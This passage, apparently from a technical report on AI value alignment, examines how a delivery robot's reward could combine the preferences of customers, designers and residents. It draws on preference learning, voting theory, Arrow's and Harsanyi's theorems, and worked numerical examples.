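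With a single group, the learned weights matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices. Two groups raised this only to 81.5%, and three to 84.5%. The researchers preferred three, with these averages over ten runs:

| Group | Travellers | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
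| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

In the time group, 23% were travelling on business, compared with 9% of the whole sample. In the cost group, 16% were on shopping trips, compared with 8% overall, and incomes were lower. The program had no data on trip purpose or income, so the groups reflect real differences among the travellers.

I would be more cautious about the "comfort" group. In 28% of the pairs, nothing constrained how the program scored comfort, so "comfort" may simply cover whatever time and cost failed to explain. The gain from grouping is also modest compared with a result in the paper's appendix, where one flexible reward model, trained on everyone's choices together and with no values built in, matched 96.4% of them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take this to mean that people's preferences are more complicated than weights on three simple values, and they accept the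 lower figure in return for a reward that people can read. The 96.4% figure may also be partly due to the survey. No two travellers judged the same pair of routes, so their answers never directly contradict each other, and a flexible enough model can fit nearly every answer with one reward.

The travellers are also end users, as this report uses the term. To learn what residents think of a delivery robot, somebody would have to ask them the questions.

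Travellers in the survey picked one route at a time, but a robot makes a long series of decisions. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extended the method to whole runs in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learns a reward and a policy for each group, and it keeps collecting comparisons between new runs as the policies improve.

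The researchers tested the program on simulated people. In one simulation, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences. In the other, 28 car users weighed reaching the destination against pedestrians' safety and a smooth ride. On comparisons kept out of training, the learned groups matched 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8% of the car users', compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an existing method. The program usually found four groups of firefighters where the simulation had five, and four to six groups of car users where it had 14. These tests favored the program because the researchers gave the simulated people fixed weights on agreed values, which the program assumes but real residents may not have.

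### What people mean by "respect"

People seem to disagree about what a value means when asked to define it. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people at the University of Waterloo to define "respectful" behaviour for a simulated farm worker. The worker moved around a small grid of four orchards, each with a different owner, and could pick apples or collect rubbish.

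Each participant watched a few varied clips and explained in a chat whether the worker had been respectful. A language model guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider, and the person could then revise the definition. Next, the system showed the clip it was least sure about and asked for one more explanation. The language model then served as that person's reward function by judging, from the whole conversation, whether new behaviour was respectful. The conversation took about 16 minutes.

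Participants then all labelled a shared set of 50 clips. After adjustment for how common each label was, the personal reward functions matched their owners' labels on 68% of clips, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective questions and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in unavoidable crashes, and the corresponding figures were 65% and 53%.

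People's definitions of respect varied widely. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier and longer account, lists 12 features that participants used. One person cared only about whether the worker stayed in its own orchard, while three people used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. Some thought it fine to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done so first, and some wanted the worker to collect rubbish before it picked apples. These rules depend on the order of events, so a reward based only on the current state and action cannot express them unless the state records earlier events.

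Blair and colleagues argue that these differences are real and not noise. A small neural network scored 59% when they trained it on 30 labels from each person separately, but only 48%, no better than guessing, when they trained it on everyone's labels together. If people had shared one definition but applied it carelessly, pooling their labels should have averaged out the mistakes.

The comparison is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The pooled network had 21 times as many labels but hardly any more clips, since everyone labelled the same ones. Participants also agreed with each other more than chance would predict (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a better pooled model should have beaten guessing. For the car dilemmas, where agreement was higher (0.46), pooling did no harm. One type of network scored 79% on individual labels and 77% on pooled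 ones, and another scored 67% and 77%. All of these beat the dialogue system's 65%, although they needed 30 labels from each person. The participants were few, young and from one university, and nobody trained a robot on the resulting rewards.

### Error or disagreement?

When two signals conflict, a robot can treat them as noisy evidence of one true reward or as accurate evidence of two different rewards. This choice affects how it then acts.

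Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, work out the first reading in detail. In their example, Alice says that she wants avocado toast, but she almost always eats cake. A program that learns from her words infers with high confidence that she wants toast, while one that learns from her behaviour infers with high confidence that she wants cake. At least one program is wrong, whether Alice mentioned toast to impress her friends or really wants to eat better and gives in to cake in weak moments.

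Multiplying the two probabilities, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence, can give absurd results. Suppose that someone who wants cake would ask for toast with probability 0.001, and that someone who wants toast would keep eating cake with probability 0.001. Cake and toast then each score about 0.001. If a third possibility, that Alice wants pasta, gives each observation a probability of 0.05, it scores 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The robot therefore concludes that she most likely wants pasta, with probability 56%, although she neither asked for it nor ate it.

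When two reward functions conflict, Krasheninnikov and colleagues make the robot less certain about the reward. Their method picks a random percentage, say 30%, and simulates a batch of runs in which the robot follows the first reward in 30% of runs and the second in the rest. It then finds a single reward that would explain the whole batch. Repeating this with other percentages gives a spread of rewards that produce behaviour between that of the two originals. They prove that a robot following any reward in the spread does no worse, by the true reward, than one following the worse of the two originals.

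They tested the method in a simulated kitchen, where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One reward favoured cake and the other toast. The robot should make dough, which both need, and then wait until Alice's wishes are clearer. Robots using the method mostly did this, though they sometimes did nothing. They let one reward overwhelm the other less often than robots using simpler methods.

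Stopping at the dough is good behaviour when the robot serves one person with one true reward. But if Alice wants toast and Bob wants cake, and there is flour for only one, the robot can make the dough and wait for more information, only to confirm what each of them wants. Waiting cannot settle the conflict, because the robot was already right about both preferences. The guarantee is also too weak to help the residents in the delivery example. Of the two rewards, the customer's is worse for the residents, and following it leads to A, which gives them 0, so the guarantee ensures them no more than 0.

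Plain Bayesian updating is even less fair to the party whose choices the robot sees less often. Suppose the delivery robot believes that the one true reward is either the customers' column or the residents', and starts at even odds. Customers prefer A to D by 5 points, and residents prefer D to A by 5. With $\beta$ at 0.2, each customer who picks A over D multiplies the odds on the customers' column by $e$, about 2.7, and each resident who picks D divides them by the same factor. After ten choices by customers and five by residents, the odds are $e^5$, or 148 to 1. The robot is now more than 99% sure that the customers' column is the true one, so it takes the fast run, even though the residents' preferences haven't changed.

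A robot that maximises expected reward under such a belief in effect multiplies each of the two columns by its probability and adds the results. The probabilities act as the parties' weights, and the amount of data each party happened to supply determines them.

People can give different answers without having conflicting wishes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous questions and personal interpretation among the causes of disagreement, alongside differences in values. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers indifference, which a forced choice can hide. If 100 residents have to choose between the cycle lane and the detour and split evenly, 50 may firmly want each, or all 100 may not care and pick at random. Asking again would help distinguish these cases, since people with firm views would repeat their answers and about half of the indifferent ones would switch. A "no preference"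 button would also help. If the residents are all indifferent, the robot can take either route, but if their views are firm, it has two groups to satisfy.

### When users' corrections outweigh the designer

The same problem arises between users and designers. Under Jeon and colleagues' formula, a robot can multiply evidence from any mix of sources, including a designer's written reward and a user's corrections. If the robot treats all of this as evidence of one reward, what the designer wrote counts as a single observation, and enough user corrections will outweigh it.

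Jeon and colleagues warn that adapting to end users "takes away control from the system designers". They think this may be desirable for a home robot but not for a self-driving car, where designers may need to fix some limits before the car starts adapting. They also warn that a robot with a wrong model of people could learn a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

*Drive My Way* (2026) describes a driving system that turns a passenger's instruction and the traffic situation into settings for a reward with terms for safety, efficiency and comfort. Experts then review the settings to make sure the car still drives safely. If a passenger asks for more speed, the experts decide how much the new settings can reduce safety.

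However, giving the designer the final decision does not always protect the public. On the Quebec street where Lambert got his ticket, Tesla's software drove faster than he would have chosen, so a car that had learned from him would have exceeded the speed limit by less.

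## Combining the parties' rankings

Suppose the delivery robot has learned how each party ranks the four runs, but not how strongly each party feels. It knows that the customer prefers the fast run (A) to the cycle lane (B), but not by how much. Working with rankings alone has an attraction, since nobody has to decide how many of the customer's points are worth one of the residents'. The utilities in the delivery-robot table give these rankings:

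| Party | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End user | A | B | D | C |
| Designer | C | A | D | B |
| Society | B | C | D | A |

### A majority that goes round in a circle

Taking the options two at a time and letting the majority decide doesn't produce a winner. The user and the designer prefer A to B, the user and society prefer B to C, and the designer and society prefer C to A. Whichever of these three the robot picks, two of the three parties would rather have one of the others. The detour (D) loses to each of them by two votes to one.

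The Marquis de Condorcet described circles like this in 1785. Each party's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences that result from combining them are not. A reward function can't express the circle, because if $R(A) > R(B)$ and $R(B) > R(C)$, then $R(A) > R(C)$, but the majority prefers C to A. Holding the votes in sequence doesn't solve the problem, because whoever sets the order can determine the winner. If the first vote is between A and B and the second is between the winner and C, the robot ends up with C. If the first vote is between B and C and the second is between the winner and A, it ends up with A.

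Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that one might want a rule for combining rankings to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings the parties turn out to have.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
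- **Weak Pareto:** if every party strictly prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- **Nondictatorship:** no single party gets its way on every pair where it has a strict preference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the combined order of two options depends only on how each party ranks those two.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails social ordering in the delivery example. A reward function always produces an ordering, so a rule that outputs a reward function must break one of the other four conditions. Few people would want the rule to ignore a unanimous preference or let one party dictate, so the remaining choices are to limit the rankings the rule has to handle or to let the order of A and B depend on where the parties rank C and D.

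Limiting the rankings works when the dispute is about a single quantity. Suppose the parties disagree only about the robot's top speed, and the customer's ideal is 6 km/h, the designer's 4 and the residents' 3. If each party likes speeds less the further they are from its ideal, majority voting can't produce a cycle, and the middle party's 4 km/h beats every other speed. Duncan Black proved this in 1948 for any odd number of voters. The four delivery runs don't fit on such a scale, because whichever of A, B and C was in the middle would be nobody's last choice among the three, but each of them is some party's last choice.

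*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the probability of a circle in the combined preferences approaches 1 as the number of people comparing options grows. Any such result depends on how preferences vary in the population. If people differed only over speed, there might be no circles. But a robot's behaviour usually varies in several ways, so a designer can't count on avoiding them.

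### Training one reward model is a vote

A common way to set a robot's reward is to collect comparisons from many people and train one reward model on all of them. Companies seldom hold a formal vote, but An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the formula this training minimises acts as a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one. Most of the research concerns chatbots, but the mathematics requires only options and comparisons between them, so it also applies to robots.

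Training usually fits the Bradley–Terry model, which is the two-option version of the choice formula that Jeon and colleagues use. Someone prefers option $y$ to option $z$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of $\log 2$, about 0.69, gives two-thirds. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. If everyone shares one reward function and makes the mistakes that the formula assumes, enough answers will reveal it, apart from a constant added to every option.

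When people want different things, no single reward fits them all, so training has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it does so by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

The theorem assumes unlimited answers, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can give each option any number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Raise one option's reward slightly and leave the others alone. The fit improves if the model had predicted too few wins for that option, and gets worse if it had predicted too many. At the best fit, predicted and actual wins must therefore match for every option:

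$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z).$$

Here $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of answers that prefer $y$ to $z$, and each option counts as tying with itself. The left side increases with $r(y)$, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher reward. The right side is the Borda score up to scaling and a constant, so the rewards rank the options in Borda order. Ernst Zermelo found this equation in 1929 while working out how to rank tournament players.

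In the delivery example, A gets 3 points from the user, 2 from the designer and none from society. The totals are A 5, B 5, C 5 and D 3. If each party supplies a third of the comparisons, the fitted reward is equal for A, B and C and lower by $\log 2$ for D, because A, B and C each win two-thirds of their comparisons with D. The reward function therefore doesn't represent the circle in the parties' preferences. For example, it gives C and A the same reward, although two of the three parties prefer C.

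Borda count avoids the circle by giving up independence. Suppose the designer decides the detour is better than the fast run and changes its ranking to C, D, A, B. A's score drops to 4 while B's stays at 5, so B now ranks above A, even though no party has changed its ranking of A relative to B.

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as tending to favour broadly acceptable compromises over options with both strong support and strong opposition. Here it doesn't favour D, even though no party ranks D last, because every party ranks it third. The rankings don't record that D gives each party half of what that party could have had.

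The totals also depend on who answers the questions. If the user supplies 90% of the comparisons and the other two parties 5% each, the average scores become:

| Option | Equal shares | User supplies 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: fast on the pavement | 1.67 | 2.80 |
| B: the cycle lane | 1.67 | 1.95 |
| C: slow on the pavement | 1.67 | 0.25 |
| D: the detour | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A wins when the user's share is 90%, but any share above one third is enough if the designer and society split the rest evenly. As with Bayesian updating, whoever supplies the most answers gets the most weight. A company can correct this by giving each resident's answer more weight, but it then has to decide how much.

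Some developers take a majority vote on each pair first and train only on the winner, which treats a two-to-one lead the same as a unanimous vote. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the delivery example, with equal shares, A, B and C win two contests each and D wins none. The three-way tie remains, but D now loses every comparison in the training data, so its reward keeps falling until some other part of the training stops it.

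Majority labels also make it easier for one party to determine the combined ranking. If the user supplies 51% of the answers, ordinary training still ranks C above D, as the designer and society prefer. With majority labels, every label matches the user's preference, so the combined ranking is the same as the user's.

### Near-duplicates and unanimous preferences

Logs from a delivery robot probably contain many almost identical runs, which can change the result. Suppose someone adds A′, a fast run that differs from A only in passing a lamp post on the other side. No party cares about the difference, so when A and A′ are compared, they each get half a point from each party. The Borda scores become C 7, A 6.5, A′ 6.5, B 6 and D 4. C gains most because two parties prefer it to A, and therefore also to A′. C now wins, although it is the customer's least favourite run and the added run is a near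 copy of A, the customer's favourite.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that standard reward training has this weakness. They propose weighting each option by how much of the space of possible options lies closest to it, so that options in crowded regions get less weight than isolated ones. If A and A′ share the weight that A had before, A, B and C tie again. They also prove that, with these weights, adding a near-copy barely changes the learned rewards, provided that people's preferences differ little between similar options. In a test where language models compared chatbot answers, near-copies affected the standard method significantly more than the weighted one.

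The result depends on how the designer measures similarity. Two runs may follow almost the same path, but if one passes 30 cm closer to a pram, residents won't regard them as copies. A similarity measure based only on the robot's position would treat them as near-copies and give both too little weight.

Real reward models also can't score every run independently. Robot rewards are often weighted sums of a few features, such as speed, distance from people and energy used. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that training a reward of this form can violate even weak Pareto, meaning the reward can rank one option above another that everyone prefers. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. If most of them depend mainly on speed, the fitted weights may capture speed well but misrank a few pairs on which everyone agrees. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff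 in Reward Learning* cites a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that suitably reweighting the comparisons can restore agreement with unanimous preferences. A designer can also easily check the trained reward against the pairs on which all the parties agreed.

### How much can comparisons lose?

A comparison records which option someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' comparisons. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that mentioning the grants makes 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 10 points each. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of users would choose the answer that leaves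 the grants out. Similarly, a delivery robot could learn to wait on dropped kerbs because most people slightly prefer it, even though this blocks wheelchair users.

More data of the same kind won't fix this. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two people, two options and unlimited answers, no method can always recover the average reward, and the error can be arbitrarily large. But Siththaranjan and colleagues find that training usually puts the options in the right order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every option. They also warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous.

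One proposed remedy is a model that learns a spread of scores for each option, so that a wide spread can reveal disagreement. Researchers tested it on chatbot comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new model, which scored each answer near the bottom of its spread, did so on 13%. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

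Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers, so a method with a distortion of 2 can lose half the achievable utility. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and can be averaged across people, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities and a common reliability $\beta$.

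If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$K = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options. Borda count, and therefore standard reward training, can do worse than $K$ but never worse than $K^2$. The earlier example of the hurried customer used a $\beta$ of 0.2 on a ten-point scale, which is 2 on this one. That makes $K$ about 1.3 and $K^2$ about 1.7. With a $\beta$ of 10, they are about 5 and 25.

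More reliable answers make the result worse because mistakes carry information about how strongly people feel. Someone who barely prefers A to B often picks B by accident, while someone who strongly prefers A almost never does. The share of wins therefore partly indicates the strength of a preference, until people become so reliable that weak and strong preferences produce the same answers.

Suppose about 5% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With a $\beta$ of 10, every comparison splits evenly, because the minority's strong preference for the special option offsets the majority's slight preference against it. The special option has about five times the average utility of any other, but no voting rule can identify it from these comparisons.

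Results are worse when training must keep the policy close to an existing one, a common precaution. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose that almost all the comparisons involve C, which the existing robot hardly ever does. The model fits those comparisons well at the expense of the rare ones between A and B. But the robot can't switch to C, so it must choose between A and B, the pair that the model got wrong. According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), the loss falls back to roughly $\beta$ times a constant if both runs in each comparison are independent samples of the existing policy's behaviour. Designers would therefore do well to ask people about runs that the robot actually makes. The same work also bounds each group's loss relative to the best result that group could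 have had, which matters here because a good average can hide a very bad result for one party.

Gölz and colleagues find that a different method, Nash learning, achieves the lowest possible distortion, $K$, with or without the limit on change. It drops the reward function and chooses a lottery over options that no other lottery beats on average. In the delivery example, this lottery gives A, B and C a one-third chance each, so every party gets its favourite run on a third of deliveries and its least favourite on another third. Residents might not accept the fast run on a third of evenings, even if a fair lottery chose it. If the user supplies 90% of the comparisons, the lottery picks A every time.

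A delivery company can also record which party gave each answer, an advantage that these theorems leave out. According to Halpern and colleagues, two answers per person can be enough, under mild conditions, to reveal the mix of preferences in a population. The company could instead train a separate model for each party and combine them only when the robot has to act.

### Voting while the robot runs

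Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, tried a version of this on a simulated traffic light where two one-way roads cross. They trained one network to minimise the number of times cars stop and another to minimise how long they wait. Each network uses its own measure to estimate the total future reward of every action the light could take. The program rescales each network's estimates to add up to 1.

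Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the junction vote for either fewer stops or shorter waits for everyone, not just themselves. Each goal has its own network, which scores the possible actions. Under proportional voting, the program multiplies each network's scores by its goal's share of the votes, adds them up for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Under majority voting, it uses only the network whose goal won the most votes.

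Suppose six drivers vote for fewer stops and four for shorter waits. The stops network gives 0.55 to keeping the light as it is and 0.45 to switching it, while the waiting network gives 0.10 and 0.90. Weighted by vote share, keeping the light scores 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.37, and switching scores 0.63. The light switches because the waiting network scores the two options much further apart than the stops network does. Majority voting would have kept the light as it was, since most drivers voted for fewer stops.

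The researchers ran each method 100 times at six levels of traffic, from 17 to 64 cars, with drivers evenly split between the two aims. Used alone, the stops network learned never to switch, so traffic flowed freely on one road while cars on the other waited forever. The waiting network switched constantly and caused many stops. Both voting methods avoided these extremes, though neither matched the stops network on stops or the waiting network on waiting time. Proportional voting beat majority voting at four of the six traffic levels and tied at one. At the other, it had fewer stops but longer waits.

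The results were closer when voting was compared with a single combined reward. In light traffic, a reward that multiplied the two measures beat voting on both stops and waits. In heavy traffic, voting matched the better of two combined rewards on each measure, while each of those rewards did badly on one measure. Voting also makes it easier for an operator to add an aim, by training one more network without retraining the others.

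The rescaled values depend on the units of each network's rewards. The researchers' formula turns estimates of 1.0 and 0.8 into 0.55 and 0.45. Multiplying that network's rewards by ten does not change how it ranks actions, but the rescaled values become 0.88 and 0.12. A designer who picks the units can therefore make one aim count for more without changing the votes.

A delivery robot is also harder to control by voting on each action than a traffic light. Each network's estimates assume that it will choose all the later actions too, but a different network may win the next vote. At a junction, this results in an extra change of lights. A delivery robot might head for the cycle lane after one vote and turn back to the pavement after the next. The customer's dinner would then be late, and residents would have to put up with the robot repeatedly crossing the kerb. Voting on whole routes before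 departure would prevent this, but with three parties and these four routes, a majority vote would produce the same cycle.

The test had only two aims, so no circle could arise and drivers had no reason to vote dishonestly. Both problems can appear once there are three aims. The simulated drivers also never changed their minds, although Korecki and colleagues had hoped that people stuck at a red light would start voting for shorter waits. Everyone with a vote was in a car at the junction, whereas most of the residents a delivery robot affects are indoors or walking past and can't vote every five seconds. Someone would have to vote for them and, under proportional voting, would be choosing how much weight the residents get.

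## Adding up the parties' utilities

If the robot has the parties' utilities and not just their rankings, it can multiply each utility by a weight, add the results and use the total as its reward. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under fairly modest assumptions, a weighted sum is the only possible welfare function.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning choices whose outcome depends partly on chance. Every policy of a delivery robot is a lottery in this sense, since nobody knows in advance who will step onto the pavement. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises:

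1. Each party's preferences between lotteries obey expected utility theory.
2. The combined preferences obey it too.
3. If every party finds one lottery at least as good as another, the combined preferences agree. If some party also strictly prefers it, so do the combined preferences.

The main requirement of expected utility theory is independence. If you prefer X to Y, you must also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a party with such preferences acts as if it gave every outcome a number and always chose the gamble with the highest average. The customer's 8 for the cycle lane (B) therefore means that the customer is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the fast run (A, worth 10) and a 20% chance of the slow run (C, worth 0). The zero and the size of a point remain arbitrary,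 as they are on the Celsius scale.

Given the three premises, the combined preferences must rank lotteries by the average of

$$W = w_1\,u_{\text{user}} + w_2\,u_{\text{designer}} + w_3\,u_{\text{society}}$$

for some positive weights. The reasoning is short. If two lotteries give each party the same average utility, the third premise makes the combined preferences indifferent between them, so $W$ can depend only on the three averages. Now toss a coin between any two lotteries. Each party's average lands halfway between its two values, and by the second premise $W$ does too. The same goes for any other odds. Only a straight-line function of the three averages behaves like this, which means a weighted sum plus a constant that never affects a choice. A zero or negative weight would break the third premise.

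Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired, and *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a self-contained proof. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a decision-maker who departs slightly from the unanimity premise still ends up close to a weighted sum. This is useful for robots that estimate preferences from data, because they will occasionally overrule a unanimous preference by accident.

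This is consistent with Arrow's theorem. Arrow looked for one rule that handles whatever rankings the parties turn out to have. Harsanyi took a single set of preferences as given, so the weights in his theorem can be different for another set.

### What the weights decide

With equal weights, the cycle lane wins the delivery example by one point. If the designer's utilities ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the slow run would win easily:

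| Option | Equal weights | Designer's column doubled |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: fast on the pavement | 16 | 22 |
| B: the cycle lane | 18 | 18 |
| C: slow on the pavement | 17 | 27 |
| D: a detour through quiet streets | 15 | 20 |

Doubling the designer's column doesn't change how the designer ranks the runs or which gambles it would accept. A smaller increase would also change the winner. If the designer's weight is $w$ and the other two are 1, C scores $7 + 10w$ and B scores 18, so C wins for any $w$ above 1.1.

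The other weights matter about as much. A customer weight below 0.875 also gives C, and one above 2 gives A. If the residents' weight falls below 0.8, the robot takes the fast run they dislike most. Harsanyi's theorem is compatible with all of these choices. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that a version of the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities is already meaningful.

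Another objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that utilities of this kind come from choices between gambles, so they may partly measure caution rather than how good an outcome is for someone. Suppose the residents were indifferent between C for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of A. They then become warier of gambling, and would now want an 85% chance of B and a 15% chance of A. Their utility for C rises from 7 to 8.5, C's total rises to 18.5, and C wins, although they find a slow robot no more pleasant to meet than before.

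Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" has never referred to one precise quantity. If so, utilities inferred from choices between gambles are as good a way as any to make the word precise, and the dispute over whether Harsanyi defended utilitarianism is largely semantic. This may well settle that dispute, but an engineer still has to decide whether a party's caution should influence the robot's route.

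### Looking for a common scale

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts Arrow's 1951 claim that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" with Harsanyi's view. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) defends such comparisons by pointing to everyday ones, such as considering which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He proposes that we estimate what another person gets from a situation using the situation itself and what we know of that person's psychology. These estimates will often be wrong, especially for people from very different backgrounds, but that does not make them meaningless. He concedes that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether admirers of an obscure art form love it as they say or are deceiving themselves.

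This method could probably help compare a customer's cold dinner with a pedestrian's fright. It is much less useful for the designer, because it relies on imagining each party's experience, and a company doesn't experience the wreck of a robot. Its owners and employees do, but their experiences may differ, and somebody would have to decide whose to count.

A more mechanical method rescales each party's utilities to run from 0 for its worst option to 10 for its best, as the delivery-robot table does. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that this prevents a party from outweighing the others by reporting enormous numbers. But the scale then depends on which options are listed. Suppose somebody adds E, a dash through a playground. The customer and the company value it exactly as they value A, but for the residents the drop from B to E is twice the drop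 from B to A. Rescaling changes the residents' column to A 5, B 10, C 8.5, D 7.5 and E 0. The totals are now A 21, B 18, C 18.5, D 17.5 and E 16, so adding E makes the robot switch to A, the fast run on the pavement.

Stretching also treats every party's range as equally important, so a customer who could lose five minutes gets the same ten points as a resident who could end up in hospital.

Another option is to give every party's utilities the same variance, a measure of how far they spread around their average. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) reports an argument for this by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord: under strong assumptions of ignorance about the options, equal variance makes every party equally likely to change the winner. In the delivery example, B stays narrowly ahead of C, by 4.87 to 4.73. But variance depends on how often each kind of option appears.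 Adding A′, the near-copy of the fast run, puts C ahead of B by 4.91 to 4.66, the same problem that near-copies caused for Borda count. The paper adds that a party can expect to lose from a compromise that uses this method, in which case it has no reason to join.

Money is the obvious common unit. The company could ask what each party would pay for each run, but a well-off customer can outbid a street of poorer residents who care more. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, show a subtler problem with adding up money values. In their example, two tax changes raise the same revenue from three households whose money values do not correspond to any common unit. Adding up the households' losses in money favours one change, while adding them up in a unit the households do share favours the other.

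Caradonna and Raines define a common unit as a standard change in the outcome that adds one point to every party's utility. They prove that a planner who has such a unit, and who otherwise meets Arrow's conditions, must add the utilities up. However, a set of parties can have several such units, which may lead to different choices. In the delivery example, moving from the detour (D) to an even lottery over A, B and C gives the customer 1 point on the table's scale, the designer a third of a point and the residents two-thirds. If this move is the standard change, the three gains count as equal, so the designer's points count three times as much as the customer's and the residents' one and a half times, and C wins. If the standard change is instead a move from D to a lottery of 32% A, 31% B and 37% C, all three parties gain 0.66 points, so their points count equally and B wins.

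*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* avoids the issue by averaging choices instead of utilities. If each party would always pick its favourite run, equal shares give A, B and C a one-third chance each. But a party that barely prefers its favourite gets the same share as one that strongly prefers it.

All of these methods are workable, but each depends on a judgement that cannot be derived from the parties' preferences. If a company reports only its final weights, readers cannot see what judgement it made.

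### Options that no weighted sum can choose

Other welfare functions favour the detour. Maximin uses only the worst-off party's utility, and D is the only run that leaves nobody on 0. The Nash product multiplies the utilities, so one 0 makes the product 0. In the last row of this table, the robot picks A, B or C at random with equal chances. Each formula in that row uses the parties' average utilities, which are 6 for the customer, 5.33 for the designer and 5.67 for the residents.

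| Option | Sum | Worst-off party | Nash product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: fast on the pavement | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| B: the cycle lane | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| C: slow on the pavement | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| D: the detour | 15 | 5 | 125 |
| Even lottery over A, B and C | 17 | 5.33 | 181 |

The best-known argument for maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. He asked what people would choose if they did not know who in society they would turn out to be, and thought they would protect the worst-off. Harsanyi had used much the same thought experiment to support adding up utilities. Someone with an equal chance of being the customer, the designer or a resident expects 6 points from B and 5 from D. Harsanyi thought a rational person would choose B because its average is higher.

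No weights give D the highest weighted sum. Every party gets more from the even lottery than from D, so with any positive weights the lottery's total is higher. The lottery's total is the average of the totals for A, B and C, so at least one of those runs must total at least as much, and therefore beat D. For some weights to select D, it would have to give each party about 5.67 points instead of 5. With equal weights, it would have to give each party more than 6.

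Maximin and the Nash product also need less, or at least different, information about scales. Doubling the designer's column doubles D's product and leaves the others at 0, so the Nash product still picks D, as does maximin in this case. But Harsanyi explains that maximin requires us to compare how well off the parties are, whereas a sum requires us to compare only their gains and losses. Suppose we decide that residents are comfortable even when a fast robot goes by, and add 6 to every number in their column. The order of the sums stays the same, but maximin now chooses A, whose worst-off party has 6 points, over D, whose worst-off parties have 5.

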